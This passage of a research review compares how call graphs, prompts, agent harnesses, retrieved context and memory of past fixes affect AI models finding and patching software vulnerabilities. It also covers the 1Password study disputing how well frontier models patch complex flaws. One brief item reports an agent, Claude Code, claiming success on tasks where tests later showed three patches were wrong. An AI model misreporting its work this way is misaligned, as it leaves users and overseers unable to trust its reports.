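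| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Composer-2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 80.0 | 72.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 86.5 | 91.5 | 71.5 | 21.0 |
| Engineered, with CodeQL graph | 80.0 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 |
| Engineered, with Trailmark graph | 91.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| Engineered, with queryable graph | 77.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Engineered, with notes only | 86.0 | 67.0 | 35.5 | 18.0 |
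| Engineered, with project documents | 84.0 | 69.0 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| Engineered, with graph, notes and documents | 83.5 | 77.5 | 32.0 | 22.5 |

Adding the CodeQL graph to the engineered prompt helped only Gemma, which found 4.5 more flaws. GPT-5.5 found 6.5 fewer, Composer 4.5 fewer and GLM-5.1 29.5 fewer. At face value, all of the improvement in the two middle models came from the engineered prompt, and the graph reduced it.

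GLM-5.1's large drop may not be due to the graph. Galea Curmi and Wilde reused the engineered-prompt results from their first experiment, where a GLM-5.1 run cost $70.80 on average. A run cost $24.10 with the CodeQL graph and $13 to $15 in the other context conditions. Composer's cost also fell, from $19.90 to $5.10. Adding a short graph to a prompt wouldn't normally make a run that much cheaper, so the earlier runs probably involved more work or were billed differently. Costs for GPT-5.5 and Gemma barely differed between the two experiments, so their results are easier to trust. They show a small loss for the strongest model and a small gain for the weakest.

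The project-documents condition is a better baseline for the other two models because it used the engineered prompt and belonged to the second experiment. Compared with documents, the CodeQL graph raised the count by 46% for Gemma, 33% for GLM-5.1 and 26% for Composer, and lowered it by 5% for GPT-5.5. This is the study's best evidence that the graph itself helps weaker models more, although the documents may have distracted the models, which would make the graph look better than it is. GLM-5.1's runs with the graph still cost almost twice as much.

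The documents did little for any model. Even with the documents and the engineered prompt together, each model's flaw count was within five of its count with the minimal prompt. Only Composer did better with everything combined than with the Trailmark graph and notes alone.

All four models did worse with the queryable graph than with the Trailmark graph already in the prompt. GPT-5.5 queried the graph in all 70 batches of files, so lack of use can't explain its low score. Gemma queried it in only 6 of 64 batches. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found, in a 20-task pilot, that an agent mostly ignored an optional call-graph tool and searched the text instead. They then wrote the call links into the code as comments so that the agent would see them without calling a tool.

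### Is the flat result real?

GPT-5.5's average change of zero includes two large changes in opposite directions. The next table gives the number of flaws found with the minimal prompt, then with the engineered prompt and CodeQL graph.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 → 78 | 72 → 82 |
| Composer-2.5 | 74 → 90 | 71 → 84 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 → 29 | 25 → 55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16 → 26 | 10 → 25 |

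(The paper's text gives GPT-5.5's changes as −17 and +5, which don't match these published counts.)

Only Composer and Gemma improved in both runs. GLM-5.1's gain came entirely from the second run. With two runs per condition, a real increase of several flaws in GPT-5.5's count could easily have gone unnoticed. The Trailmark graph did appear to help GPT-5.5, whose count was 11 flaws higher than with the minimal prompt in both runs. The engineered prompt probably accounts for part of that increase, since it added 6.5 flaws on its own.

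A second test used 21 files from C and C++ projects in CyberGym, a benchmark of published vulnerabilities. Each file contained a known flaw, which the model had to find without a description. All four models found more flaws with the CodeQL graph: Composer went from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1 from 8 to 10 and Gemma from 4 to 5. This is mildly encouraging for graphs in general, but Gemma, the weakest model, gained no more than GPT-5.5, so the test doesn't confirm that weaker models benefit more. The models may also have seen some of these published flaws in training.

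### Redundancy or saturation

If the result for GPT-5.5 really is flat, the call graph may be redundant because a strong model works out the call links itself. Alternatively, the test may be saturated, with the model already near the top of what it can measure.

Saturation doesn't fit the counts well. With the engineered prompt, GPT-5.5 found about a third of the 265 known flaws in an average run. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 with the same prompt and agent software, so many flaws were left to find. It also missed six of the 21 CyberGym flaws even with the graph.

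Newer models miss flaws too. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 examine three open-source projects with the same harness. Of the 121 potential issues left after filtering, 100 were each found by only one model. Some may not be real flaws, but it would be surprising if all three models were close to finding every flaw.

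A graph could also lower the false-report rate, the share of retained findings that later checks rejected or couldn't resolve. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 10.0% with the minimal prompt to 6.5% with the engineered prompt, and to 5.3% with the engineered prompt and CodeQL graph. GLM-5.1's rate rose from 13.3% to 28.4% and 29.4% under the same conditions. In both models, most of the change came from the prompt.

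Galea Curmi and Wilde's counts can't show whether GPT-5.5 reconstructed the call links. Bellam's *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) comes closer to testing redundancy. In 500 SWE-bench tasks, nine open models had to find the functions that a fix needed to change. They had either basic text search and file reading, or those plus a code graph and an embedding search, which finds code by similarity of meaning. In a placebo condition, the extra tools looked the same but returned random code.

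The real tools raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 2.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The placebo didn't help, so the benefit came from the information the real tools provided. With basic tools alone, the larger model's searches already found all the right code in 63% of runs, and the smaller model's in 37%. The extra tools therefore had less to add for the larger model, as the redundancy explanation predicts.

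But almost all the benefit came from the embedding search, and adding the graph to it made no measurable difference for most models. How much the larger model needed the extra tools also depended on its harness. In a plain command-line setup, where it found the right code less often without them, the tools raised its accuracy by 10.2 points. A strong model may need less help only because its other tools already work well.

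Lin and colleagues' comments gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a similarly small gain of 2.2 points in finding the right functions, but roughly halved the variation between runs. If that carries over to security reviews, a call graph could make a strong model more consistent without raising its average much. Two runs per condition would be too few to detect that gain in consistency.

Other evidence counts against call graphs being redundant. *VulContextBench* (2026) tested seven models on retrieving the code that explains a vulnerability. On average, they recovered only 22.7% of the code on the path from an attacker's input and 11.5% of the declarations and other dependencies. In some of these misses, a model found the code but labelled it with the wrong role. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tested a structural index in a coding agent, also concludes that the index doesn't merely duplicate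 what good text search finds.

Galea Curmi and Wilde report that call graphs changed the kinds of flaws models found even when the total stayed flat. Models reported fewer secrets written to logs and more cases where outside input could redirect a server's requests. A completely redundant graph shouldn't cause such a shift, although some of it could be ordinary variation between runs. Partial redundancy seems the most plausible explanation, but with only two runs, the flat result could still be noise.

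### Structure, model strength and window size

A call graph can make up for only some of a model's weakness. Gemma with the CodeQL graph still found fewer flaws than GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt. With the same engineered prompt and agent software, GLM-5.3 found 49.5 more flaws per run than GLM-5.1, a larger gain than any model got from any graph. In Bellam's study, the four-billion-parameter model with every tool still scored 4.6 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model with basic tools on a larger set of 1,250 tasks.

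Weak models also have trouble using the context they receive. When Bellam put the right location in the first search result, the 32-billion-parameter model used it more than four times as often as the 1.7-billion-parameter model, after accounting for how often each would have found it anyway. The form of the context may matter too. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged fewer vulnerable functions when Lira and colleagues added the full code of callees, whereas Gemma found more flaws with a compact graph. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that compactness was the reason, but a list of links gives a weak model less to read than full code.

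Weaker models also gain more from a harness on some tasks. The agent loop in *ChainVul*, for example, helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash but not GPT-5.5. In *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a full-featured harness beat a simple one on issue repair by about 6 points for Qwen3-Max, but by only 2.7 points for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern reversed when models had to write whole programs from scratch, where only the newest models consistently gained from the full-featured harness. Weaker models therefore benefit most only when they are good enough to use the help and the task is one that stronger models can manage without it.

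Window size doesn't explain these results. The CodeQL graph and notes averaged about 2,400 tokens per batch of files, a small fraction of a current context window. Bellam gave every model the same 32,768-token limit, so the differences between large and small models there can't come from window size either. If a short description of a program's structure improves a weak model's results, the model probably lacked information about how the code fits together, or the ability to work it out, rather than room for more code.

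Context size can still matter in long tasks. When Hu and colleagues compressed the agents' history while they wrote whole programs, scores fell by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably because the agents lost requirements and debugging details. Repairing one flaw usually involves far fewer requirements, and Belcak and colleagues found that short conversations caused little or no loss on ordinary bug fixes.

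Galea Curmi and Wilde didn't ask the models to write patches. A graph could plausibly help more with repair, and one agent in *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses a code graph to decide where a fix belongs.

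## Repair agents that search the repository

A vulnerability repair agent usually starts from a crash and works outwards, reading a small part of the program at a time. Its success depends on whether it finds the right code and what it does with it.

### From a crash to a patch

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *MEMREPAIR*, describe one such system in enough detail to follow. Given a flawed C or C++ program, MemRepair works like this:

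1. It runs the proof of concept. A sanitizer, which is a checking tool built into the test version of the program, reports the memory error and the chain of calls that led to it.
2. It searches for a name from that report, such as a function or a variable. The search tool returns the five most relevant locations, ranked by how close they are to the crash.
3. It opens the lines around those locations.
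4. It replaces a piece of the old code with new code.
5. It builds the program, then runs the proof of concept and the ordinary tests.
6. If the flaw is still there, it goes back to the search and looks elsewhere. If the flaw is gone but a test fails, it revises the patch in the same place.

In the paper's example, a program crashes at line 45 of `utils.c` while copying `len` bytes into a buffer. A search for `len` returns three short results that connect the crash to a caller in another file: the crash line, the line that defines the function, and a call in `main.c` that passes a size the user chose.

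After a failed attempt, MemRepair replaces the raw logs with a summary of the lines it visited, the edits it tried and the errors it got. It then restores the original code and tries again. Replacing the logs keeps the conversation short even when the agent reads a lot in total, as with the bug-fixing agents discussed earlier.

Repair agents spend most of their work reading code. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counted the tool calls of a single agent repairing Java programs. In one successful repair, the agent read source code 22 times, looked up references six times, made two edits and ran the tests twice.

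### Three kinds of context in AgenticRepair

*AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) splits vulnerability repair among four agents. Three gather context in parallel, and the fourth writes the patch.

- The code-structure agent traces how data and control reach the faulty memory operation, usually starting with the analysis tool CodeQL.
- The execution agent runs the proof of concept under debugging tools and records the crash, the chain of calls and the state of memory.
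- The commit-history agent reads earlier changes to the affected code to find out how the flaw arose.

Each of the three writes a short summary of its findings, including a suggested direction for the fix. The repair agent keeps all three summaries in its context while it edits, builds and tests.

A flaw in the PHP interpreter shows what each agent can contribute. A closure (a function stored as a value) held a pointer to a string that the program had already released, and destroying the closure released the string again. The execution agent detected the second release. The code-structure agent found two functions that borrowed the pointer, although the clean-up code treated the closure as its owner. The commit history showed that earlier fixes had left this inconsistency in place. AgenticRepair's patch gave the closure its own reference to the string in both functions. All of this happened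 in one file, so a flaw can depend on several functions even when they are in the same file.

Fu and colleagues tested the system on SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 real flaws in C and C++ projects. Of these, 200 have CVE numbers and 100 come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software automatically. Each task supplies the repository, a sanitizer report and a short description. A patch succeeds if the program compiles and the proof of concept no longer triggers a sanitizer error. The strict version also requires the program to finish with exit code zero, which usually means it ran normally.

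AgenticRepair, using GPT-5.2, repaired 220 of the 300 flaws (73.3%). Smolagents, the general agent framework it is built on, repaired 134 (44.7%) with the same model. The paper also lists OpenHands, SWE-agent and Aider at 23.5% to 34.0% on the 200 CVE flaws, but those agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so their scores are weak evidence about the value of the design.

### Removing one context at a time

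Fu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and reran it on the 200 CVE flaws. The medium test in this table checks for the exit code specified in the benchmark rather than always requiring zero.

| Version of AgenticRepair | Repaired, strict test | Repaired, medium test |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 150 (75.0%) | 160 (80.0%) |
| Without code structure | 147 (73.5%) | 153 (76.5%) |
| Without execution data | 149 (74.5%) | 155 (77.5%) |
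| Without commit history | 146 (73.0%) | 153 (76.5%) |
| One agent instead of four | 61 (30.5%) | 110 (55.0%) |
| GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 | 100 (50.0%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| GPT-5-nano instead of GPT-5.2 | 20 (10.0%) | 37 (18.5%) |

In the strict test, the system made three fewer repairs without code structure, one fewer without execution data and four fewer without commit history. These differences are too small to rank the three contexts. Bjarnason and colleagues compared identical agent runs that differed by more than this, even on a larger benchmark, where scores should be steadier. All three reduced versions did worse than the full system in both tests, which mildly suggests that each context helps. But every comparison uses the same full run, so one lucky run could produce the whole pattern.

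Overlap between the contexts seems to explain the results better than Fu and colleagues' conclusion that they are complementary. Removing one hurt less than it should have if the contexts were mainly complementary, and all three agents start from the same sanitizer report, look for the relevant files and switch to ordinary command-line inspection after a few steps. The repair agent can also fill gaps itself, and it made 8,616 tool calls over the benchmark, 96% of them on the command line.

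The 1.5-point loss suggests only that a ready-made summary of the code structure adds little when the agent has the other two summaries. The structure itself may still matter to a repair, because the agent had the whole repository and could trace the calls without the summary. Nobody tested the repair agent with all three summaries removed, which would have measured their combined value.

The large drop with a single agent is uncertain evidence against putting everything in one conversation. Fu and colleagues say the agent still had all the information but struggled to process it. The drop was 44.5 points in the strict test but 25 in the medium one. The strict test may count some good repairs as failures, because a program that correctly rejects a malformed file often exits with an error code. Plain Smolagents, without the extra contexts, also repaired 45.0% of the same flaws in the strict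 test, compared with 30.5% for the single agent that had them. Either the extra text did harm or the single-agent version was poorly set up, and the published results don't show which.

The full system failed on 80 of the 300 flaws, and in 53 of those cases Git could not apply the patch because the patch file was corrupt. Another 22 patches failed other conditions of the proof-of-concept run, such as parsing checks. In eight failed repairs of exiv2, a library for image metadata, the agent had edited at least one of the right files, but the median patch changed about 2,000 lines across six files. Missing context might explain some of these large patches. Even so, checking that each patch applies, and retrying when it doesn't, would probably save more repairs than any of the three contexts did in the ablation.

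### Past fixes instead of more code

MemRepair adds information from outside the program, held in three stores that Liu and colleagues call memories. The first contains 14,063 past vulnerability fixes from a public dataset. The second records why MemRepair's own successful patches worked, and the third records how it turned failed patches into successful ones. For a new flaw, MemRepair looks for entries from the same project with the same type of weakness and the same language. If it finds fewer than two, it also searches other projects.

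On the 200 CVE flaws in SEC-bench, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the results were:

| System | Repaired |
|---|---|
| MemRepair without any memory | 36.0% |
| With past fixes only | 42.0% |
| With explanations of its own successes only | 48.0% |
| With its failed-then-corrected patches only | 50.5% |
| With all three | 58.0% |
| OpenHands, with the same checking tool | 38.5% |

The 22-point gain from memory is much larger than any effect in AgenticRepair's context ablation, and it didn't require the model to see more of the program. Most of MemRepair's advantage over OpenHands came after the search, since it was no better at finding the right files. In 120 tasks, MemRepair edited every file that the developers had changed, and it produced a correct repair in 86 of them. OpenHands edited every such file in 126 tasks but produced a correct repair in only 65.

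The second and third memories start empty and grow during the benchmark, so later tasks benefit from earlier ones, often in the same project. By the end, they held 116 and 86 entries. A company using such an agent would get the same benefit, so this is a fair test of that use, but the score may depend on the order of the tasks. The system excludes the entry for the flaw under repair and, within the same project, entries for flaws with later CVE numbers. Liu and colleagues describe no such rule for fixes from other projects, so some of those fixes might not have existed when the flaw was new.

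In 30 of its 116 successful repairs, MemRepair didn't edit all the files that the developers had changed. One was in njs, a JavaScript engine, where an invalid object arose in one file and caused a crash in another. The developers fixed the code that produced the object, while MemRepair added a guard where the crash occurred. The libgit2 maintainers also had to choose between these two kinds of fix. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, the developers fixed memory leaks in two files. MemRepair fixed only the one that the proof of concept reached, and the benchmark accepted the patch.

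AgenticRepair's 75.0% on the CVE flaws is well above MemRepair's 58.0%, but they used different models, so we can't tell from these results whether gathering context works better than remembering fixes. An agent could also combine the two methods.

### Only the code that ran during the attack

Wang and Meng's *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* provides the best evidence on how much code a security repair needs. Their system, SlicePatch, repairs PHP web applications. PHP programs can choose which file to load or which function to call at run time, so a call graph built from the source code alone often can't show where a call leads.

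SlicePatch replays the proof of concept, records which functions run and which names the program chooses, and discards the functions that never ran. A language model then identifies the line where the attack takes effect. Ordinary software works backwards from that line and keeps the functions that can affect it through control flow or data flow. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, this reduced 1.84 million lines to about 16,100 and then to 1,486.

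Wang and Meng collected 96 flaws in 12 applications, most of them SQL injections, where an attacker's input changes a database query. They gave GPT-5 four different amounts of code. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Code supplied | Repaired | Too long for the window | Repaired, among those that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of the code that ran | 91 | 0 | 95% |
| Vulnerable function only | 75 | 4 | 82% |
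| All the code that ran | 70 | 9 | 80% |
| Whole application | 26 | 50 | 57% |

(The four overflows with only one function are odd, and the paper doesn't explain them.)

Code from other functions clearly helped, since the slice led to 16 more repairs than the vulnerable function alone. This is consistent with the argument that large windows help with dependencies between functions. But supplying all the code that ran led to 21 fewer repairs than the slice, and overflow accounts for only nine of those lost repairs. Irrelevant code probably caused the rest.

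The whole-application row is one of the few results in vulnerability repair where the context window was the limit. More than half of the flaws went unrepaired because the code didn't fit. A larger window would have let GPT-5 attempt some of them, but it might not have helped much. At ten tokens a line, the six largest applications, which contain 37 of the 96 flaws, would overflow even a million-token window. Where the whole application did fit, presumably in the smaller programs, GPT-5 still repaired only 57% of the flaws.

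This method suits injection flaws because they involve a value that passes from a web request to a dangerous operation. I expect slicing to be less reliable for flaws caused by missing code, such as a permission check that no function performs.

SlicePatch works only from the path that the attack took. To partly make up for this, it sends altered requests to the original and patched applications and compares the responses, which catches some patches that block only the original attack.

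### Finding the function and fixing several files

In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well an agent repairs flaws that it must first find. Their benchmark includes 230 flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go whose repairs can be checked with a security test and unit tests. In one setting, the model received the functions that needed changing. In the other, an agent received the repository and a description of the flaw. The table shows how many of the 230 flaws Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired.

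| What Gemini 2.5 Pro had | No test feedback | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The functions, no tools | 52 | 122 |
| The functions, in SWE-agent | 53 | 105 |
| The functions, in OpenHands | 49 | 129 |
| The repository only, in SWE-agent | 32 | 87 |
| The repository only, in OpenHands | 43 | 82 |

Once the model had the right functions, access to the rest of the repository made little difference. Without feedback, SWE-agent repaired one more flaw than the plain model while using about 50 times as many tokens. Feedback on why a patch had failed helped far more, although it came from the same tests used to score the repairs.

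With feedback, OpenHands repaired 47 fewer flaws when it had to find the functions itself than when it was given them. This difference somewhat overstates how much searching hurt repair, because the supplied functions also reveal where the developers made their fix. VulnRepairEval, another benchmark, supplies only the vulnerable files, which likewise removes most of the search that a large context window might help with.

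Broad access can also mislead an agent. In go-getter, a tool for downloading files, the fix was to add a marker in two places so that Git would not treat a web address as a command option. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fix when it had only the functions. In OpenHands, the same model rewrote several other Git commands and left out the marker. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's view of the whole codebase. But 17 of the agent's 32 steps failed because the text it tried to replace was missing or appeared more than once, so editing errors may explain the failure as much as distraction does.

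PatchEval also breaks down its results by the number of files in the developers' fix, for the setting that supplies the functions and gives no feedback.

| Files in the developers' fix | Flaws | Average repaired, 13 models and agents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 202 | 41.5 (20.5%) | 48 | 50 |
| Two | 21 | 1.3 (6.2%) | 4 | 3 |
| Three or more | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

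Fixes that span files were much harder on average, but it isn't clear that the file boundary is the reason. The average success rate also fell with the length of the fix, from 32.5% for fixes of up to five lines to 7.7% for those of more than 20. Wei and colleagues don't compare single-file and multi-file fixes of the same length.

Window size doesn't explain the drop. The models' windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens, but the plain models used fewer than 11,000 tokens per repair on average. GPT-4.1, with a million-token window, and DeepSeek-R1, with a 128,000-token window, each repaired one of the 21 two-file flaws.

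A fix can be scattered even within one file. In Cortex, a monitoring system, the developers made four separate changes to one file to stop users from pointing a setting at a secret file. Every model and agent failed, and Wei and colleagues report that all of them left out the check on the global settings. The developers changed the function that needed this check, so it was presumably in the prompt.

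Fu and colleagues report a more encouraging figure for AgenticRepair, which edited more than one file in 90 of its 220 successful repairs (41%). However, the agent chose which files to edit, and some of those edits may have been unnecessary. By comparison, developers changed an average of 1.28 files to fix the 116 SEC-bench flaws that MemRepair repaired, so at most 28% of the developers' fixes spanned more than one file.

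MemRepair repaired 58.2% of the 225 PatchEval flaws that Liu and colleagues could run. They compare this with 37.8% for SWE-agent and 35.6% for OpenHands, both given feedback and only the repository. Those agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MemRepair ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the agent's design. Liu and colleagues also don't break down their result by the number of files.

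### Design or model

Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a system's design from that of its model by running several designs with the same two models. They used 19 flaws in Java projects from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each system received the code change that had introduced the flaw, which makes the search much easier.

| Design | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
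|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
| One agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | – | 16 |

They conclude that agent design and the number of repair attempts matter more than the model's ability alone. The table supports this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repaired twice as many flaws when run in Claude Code as when run as several specialised agents. With GPT-5, the number of flaws repaired differed by at most one across the three designs. Claude Code's lead of three flaws over the single agent with Sonnet 4.5 could easily be chance, since there were only 19 tasks.

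Claude Code also reported success on all 19 tasks, but Xu and colleagues ran the full tests and found three of those reports wrong. In one case, which involved a flaw in the coordination service ZooKeeper, the agent stopped before checking its patch against every input that triggers the flaw, and a larger context window would not have made it run those checks.

Their records of failed runs are some evidence that search is a bottleneck. In the failed Tika tasks, the multi-agent system kept returning to the agent that retrieves code and never settled on where the flaw was. But hard flaws may just lead to more searching, as with the long runs on ordinary bugs.

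AgenticRepair's results allow a larger comparison, with 200 flaws and three models. The percentages are from the strict test.

| Model | Smolagents | AgenticRepair | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 75.0% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5% | 50.0% | +15.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.5% | 10.0% | −1.5 |

An agent's design and its model both strongly affect repair, and the effect of each depends on the other. The more elaborate design helped the strongest model most and didn't help the weakest. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini both have a context window of 400,000 tokens, so window size can't explain the 25-point gap between them in AgenticRepair.

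A model can also perform poorly in a particular harness. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 45 of the PatchEval flaws in SWE-agent but only six in Claude Code, where 218 attempts ran past the 30-minute limit. Wei and colleagues suspect that Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models, works poorly with others.

None of these studies varied the context window while keeping the agent fixed. SlicePatch came closest by counting the prompts that overflowed, but it varied the supplied code instead of the window. Belcak and colleagues limited the agent's conversations but tested only ordinary bugs. Running AgenticRepair or MemRepair on SEC-bench under similar limits would test whether short conversations are also enough for security flaws, where the median sanitizer report alone is about 1,200 tokens long and the agent may need to keep several callers in context while it edits.

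## Six complex vulnerabilities and a disputed failure rate

Most scores for repair agents depend on a single proof of concept, so they don't show how often a patch leaves other routes to the flaw open. In August 2026, 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet that applied a stricter standard to six recent, unusually hard vulnerabilities. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch these flaws thousands of times. By their count, only 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, replied that the benchmark was misleading and that 86% of the patches it counted had blocked the supplied exploit.

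### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also required that each official fix touch several files, functions or code paths and make nontrivial changes.

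Mierczuk and colleagues gave the agents the whole codebase and its documentation, but not the official fix. They varied how the agent worked: it made one attempt, made repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, or explored freely. They also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, which differed in style and in how accurate and complete their information was. With 20 patches for each combination, the total was:

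2 models × 6 flaws × 3 working modes × 9 prompts × 20 patches = 6,480

The researchers excluded 400 patches because the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix. Both models then graded each of the remaining 6,080, and the researchers averaged the grades. The table gives the results from 1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

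| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Complete fix, other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Complete fix, but with unwanted changes in behaviour | 20.1% |
| Flaw left open, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

Most patches in the last row failed because they were incomplete. Of all patches, 51.5% left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one, according to 山下's (2026) Japanese news report on the revised paper, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*. About 2% must therefore have done both.

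The averages come from only six vulnerabilities, and results varied widely among them. Six other complex vulnerabilities could have produced quite different averages, no matter how many patches the models wrote for each.

### Patches that covered part of the flaw

The Chrome flaw is a use-after-free in code that lets web pages work with a user's files on macOS. Many patches had the right overall design and fixed the original unsafe use, but left the same kind of flaw in a callback, a function that the program hands over to run later. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that draws on the paper's later sections, this happened in 38.5% to 41.9% of the patches with the right design.

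To check one of these patches, a reviewer has to follow the program beyond the edited function to work out when the callback runs and whether the memory still exists by then. Advocates of large context windows have this kind of control flow in mind. The graders missed the problem too, and counted many of these patches as clean fixes.

In Spring AI, user input could reach an expression evaluator, a component that runs small pieces of code, and the evaluator had too few restrictions. Both models often wrote patches that escaped certain characters so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. This may stop the exploit that the model was shown, but a different input might still get through. A proper fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

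1Password calls such patches fragile. It found this weakness in more than a third of the patches graded as complete fixes, whether or not they also changed behaviour. 1Password reports on its research page that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly, which is about what would remain if a third of the 26.0% were fragile.

More generally, 山下 reports that agents tended to close the path exercised by the supplied test and overlook neighbouring paths with the same flaw, leaving the fix partial. They also tended to concentrate on the code in front of them and miss related code in other files.

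### Grading errors that favoured the models

The automatic grades matched the researchers' review in 65.9% of cases, according to flyingpenguin. The scale had five grades, so some disagreements may have been about whether a complete fix also changed the program's behaviour, not about whether the flaw was gone. Even so, that level of agreement is a weak basis for a figure given to a tenth of a percentage point.

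One easily measured grading error involves the Linux flaw that researchers call "Copy Fail". Its official fix contained an off-by-one error. The maintainers corrected it in the next commit, but the graders had only the first fix as their reference. The same error appeared in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches, and the graders caught it in only 24 of those 248. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%.

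flyingpenguin argues that errors like these make the headline figures false and calls them disinformation. That charge is overstated, since Mierczuk and colleagues documented the errors in their own paper, although they left them out of the abstract and the blog post. The errors also point the wrong way for anyone defending the models. If the graders missed defects, the true share of clean fixes was probably below 26.0%, unless they also rejected many good patches.

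A fairer criticism is that the paper has no human baseline. The first official fix for Copy Fail was defective, so developers also make mistakes on flaws this hard to fix. Without people attempting the same six repairs under similar limits, the 26.0% can't show that the models are worse than human programmers.

### The reply from Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits published *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* on 15 September 2026. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises the main objections:

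- Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix.
- Some prompts prohibited testing.
- The models ran only at their default reasoning settings, not the highest available.
- Of 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. This count leaves out cases where the agent seems to have used the official fix.

According to 山下, 24.7% of patches were clean when the prompt suggested no fix, but only 7.4% were clean when it suggested a plausible fix that was wrong. This is reasonable to test, because developers and scanning tools do sometimes pass on a bad diagnosis. But the wrong suggestions lower the average for reasons that have little to do with how well a properly instructed model can repair code.

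It is unclear how much the bad prompts lower the average. 1Password reports 31% clean fixes when the prompt contained only verified, correct guidance, and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. By those figures, about 69% of patches would still fall short of a clean fix if every bad prompt were removed. However, flyingpenguin gives the original paper's figures as 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The figures for wrong guidance agree, so those for correct guidance may cover different prompts, or the revision may have changed the calculation. If 65.0% is the better estimate, the objection about bad prompts is much stronger.

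The ban on testing could also have affected the results. In PatchEval, feedback from tests more than doubled the number of flaws that Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired when it had the right functions. The effect of the default settings is harder to judge. ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high effort. Their attempts cost an average of $2.11 and $2.81 respectively, including validation. More effort might have produced better patches, and both companies have since released stronger models.

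Wheeler adds that the study clearly limited itself to complex vulnerabilities, but news summaries often left that out. The title of a sympathetic podcast episode, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), left it out too. The 26.0% figure is weak evidence about most vulnerabilities, which are easier to fix than these six.

*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the original paper's scholarship. The original paper describes comments from three people in the industry as peer review and says there is very little earlier work on the subject, though Hussain points to an existing benchmark from Meta. Hussain also argues that critics don't have to supply the correct figure to show that one is unreliable. That is true, but discrediting the 26.0% figure therefore doesn't establish that the models did well.

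1Password updated its work on 26 October, and the new titles of the summary and paper both specify complex, novel vulnerabilities. 1Password now says that feedback suggested its default settings, cost limits and possibly incorrect guidance may have limited the tools' performance. It defends these as plausible constraints on real developers and suggests testing whether stronger verification changes the results. The revised summary keeps the 26.0% figure and doesn't name Trail of Bits or discuss the 86%.

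Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. 1Password sells password managers and other security products, and advertises them on the same page as its research. Trail of Bits sells security consulting and says its review drew on data from that work. It also works with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, a programme described in Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The 1Password paper criticises two patches from that programme, so Trail of Bits was defending its own work as well as disputing a benchmark. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, notes that all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from there.

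1Password released all 6,480 patches and the software that generated and graded them, so anyone who distrusts both firms can check at least some of the claims directly.

### Why 86% is an upper bound

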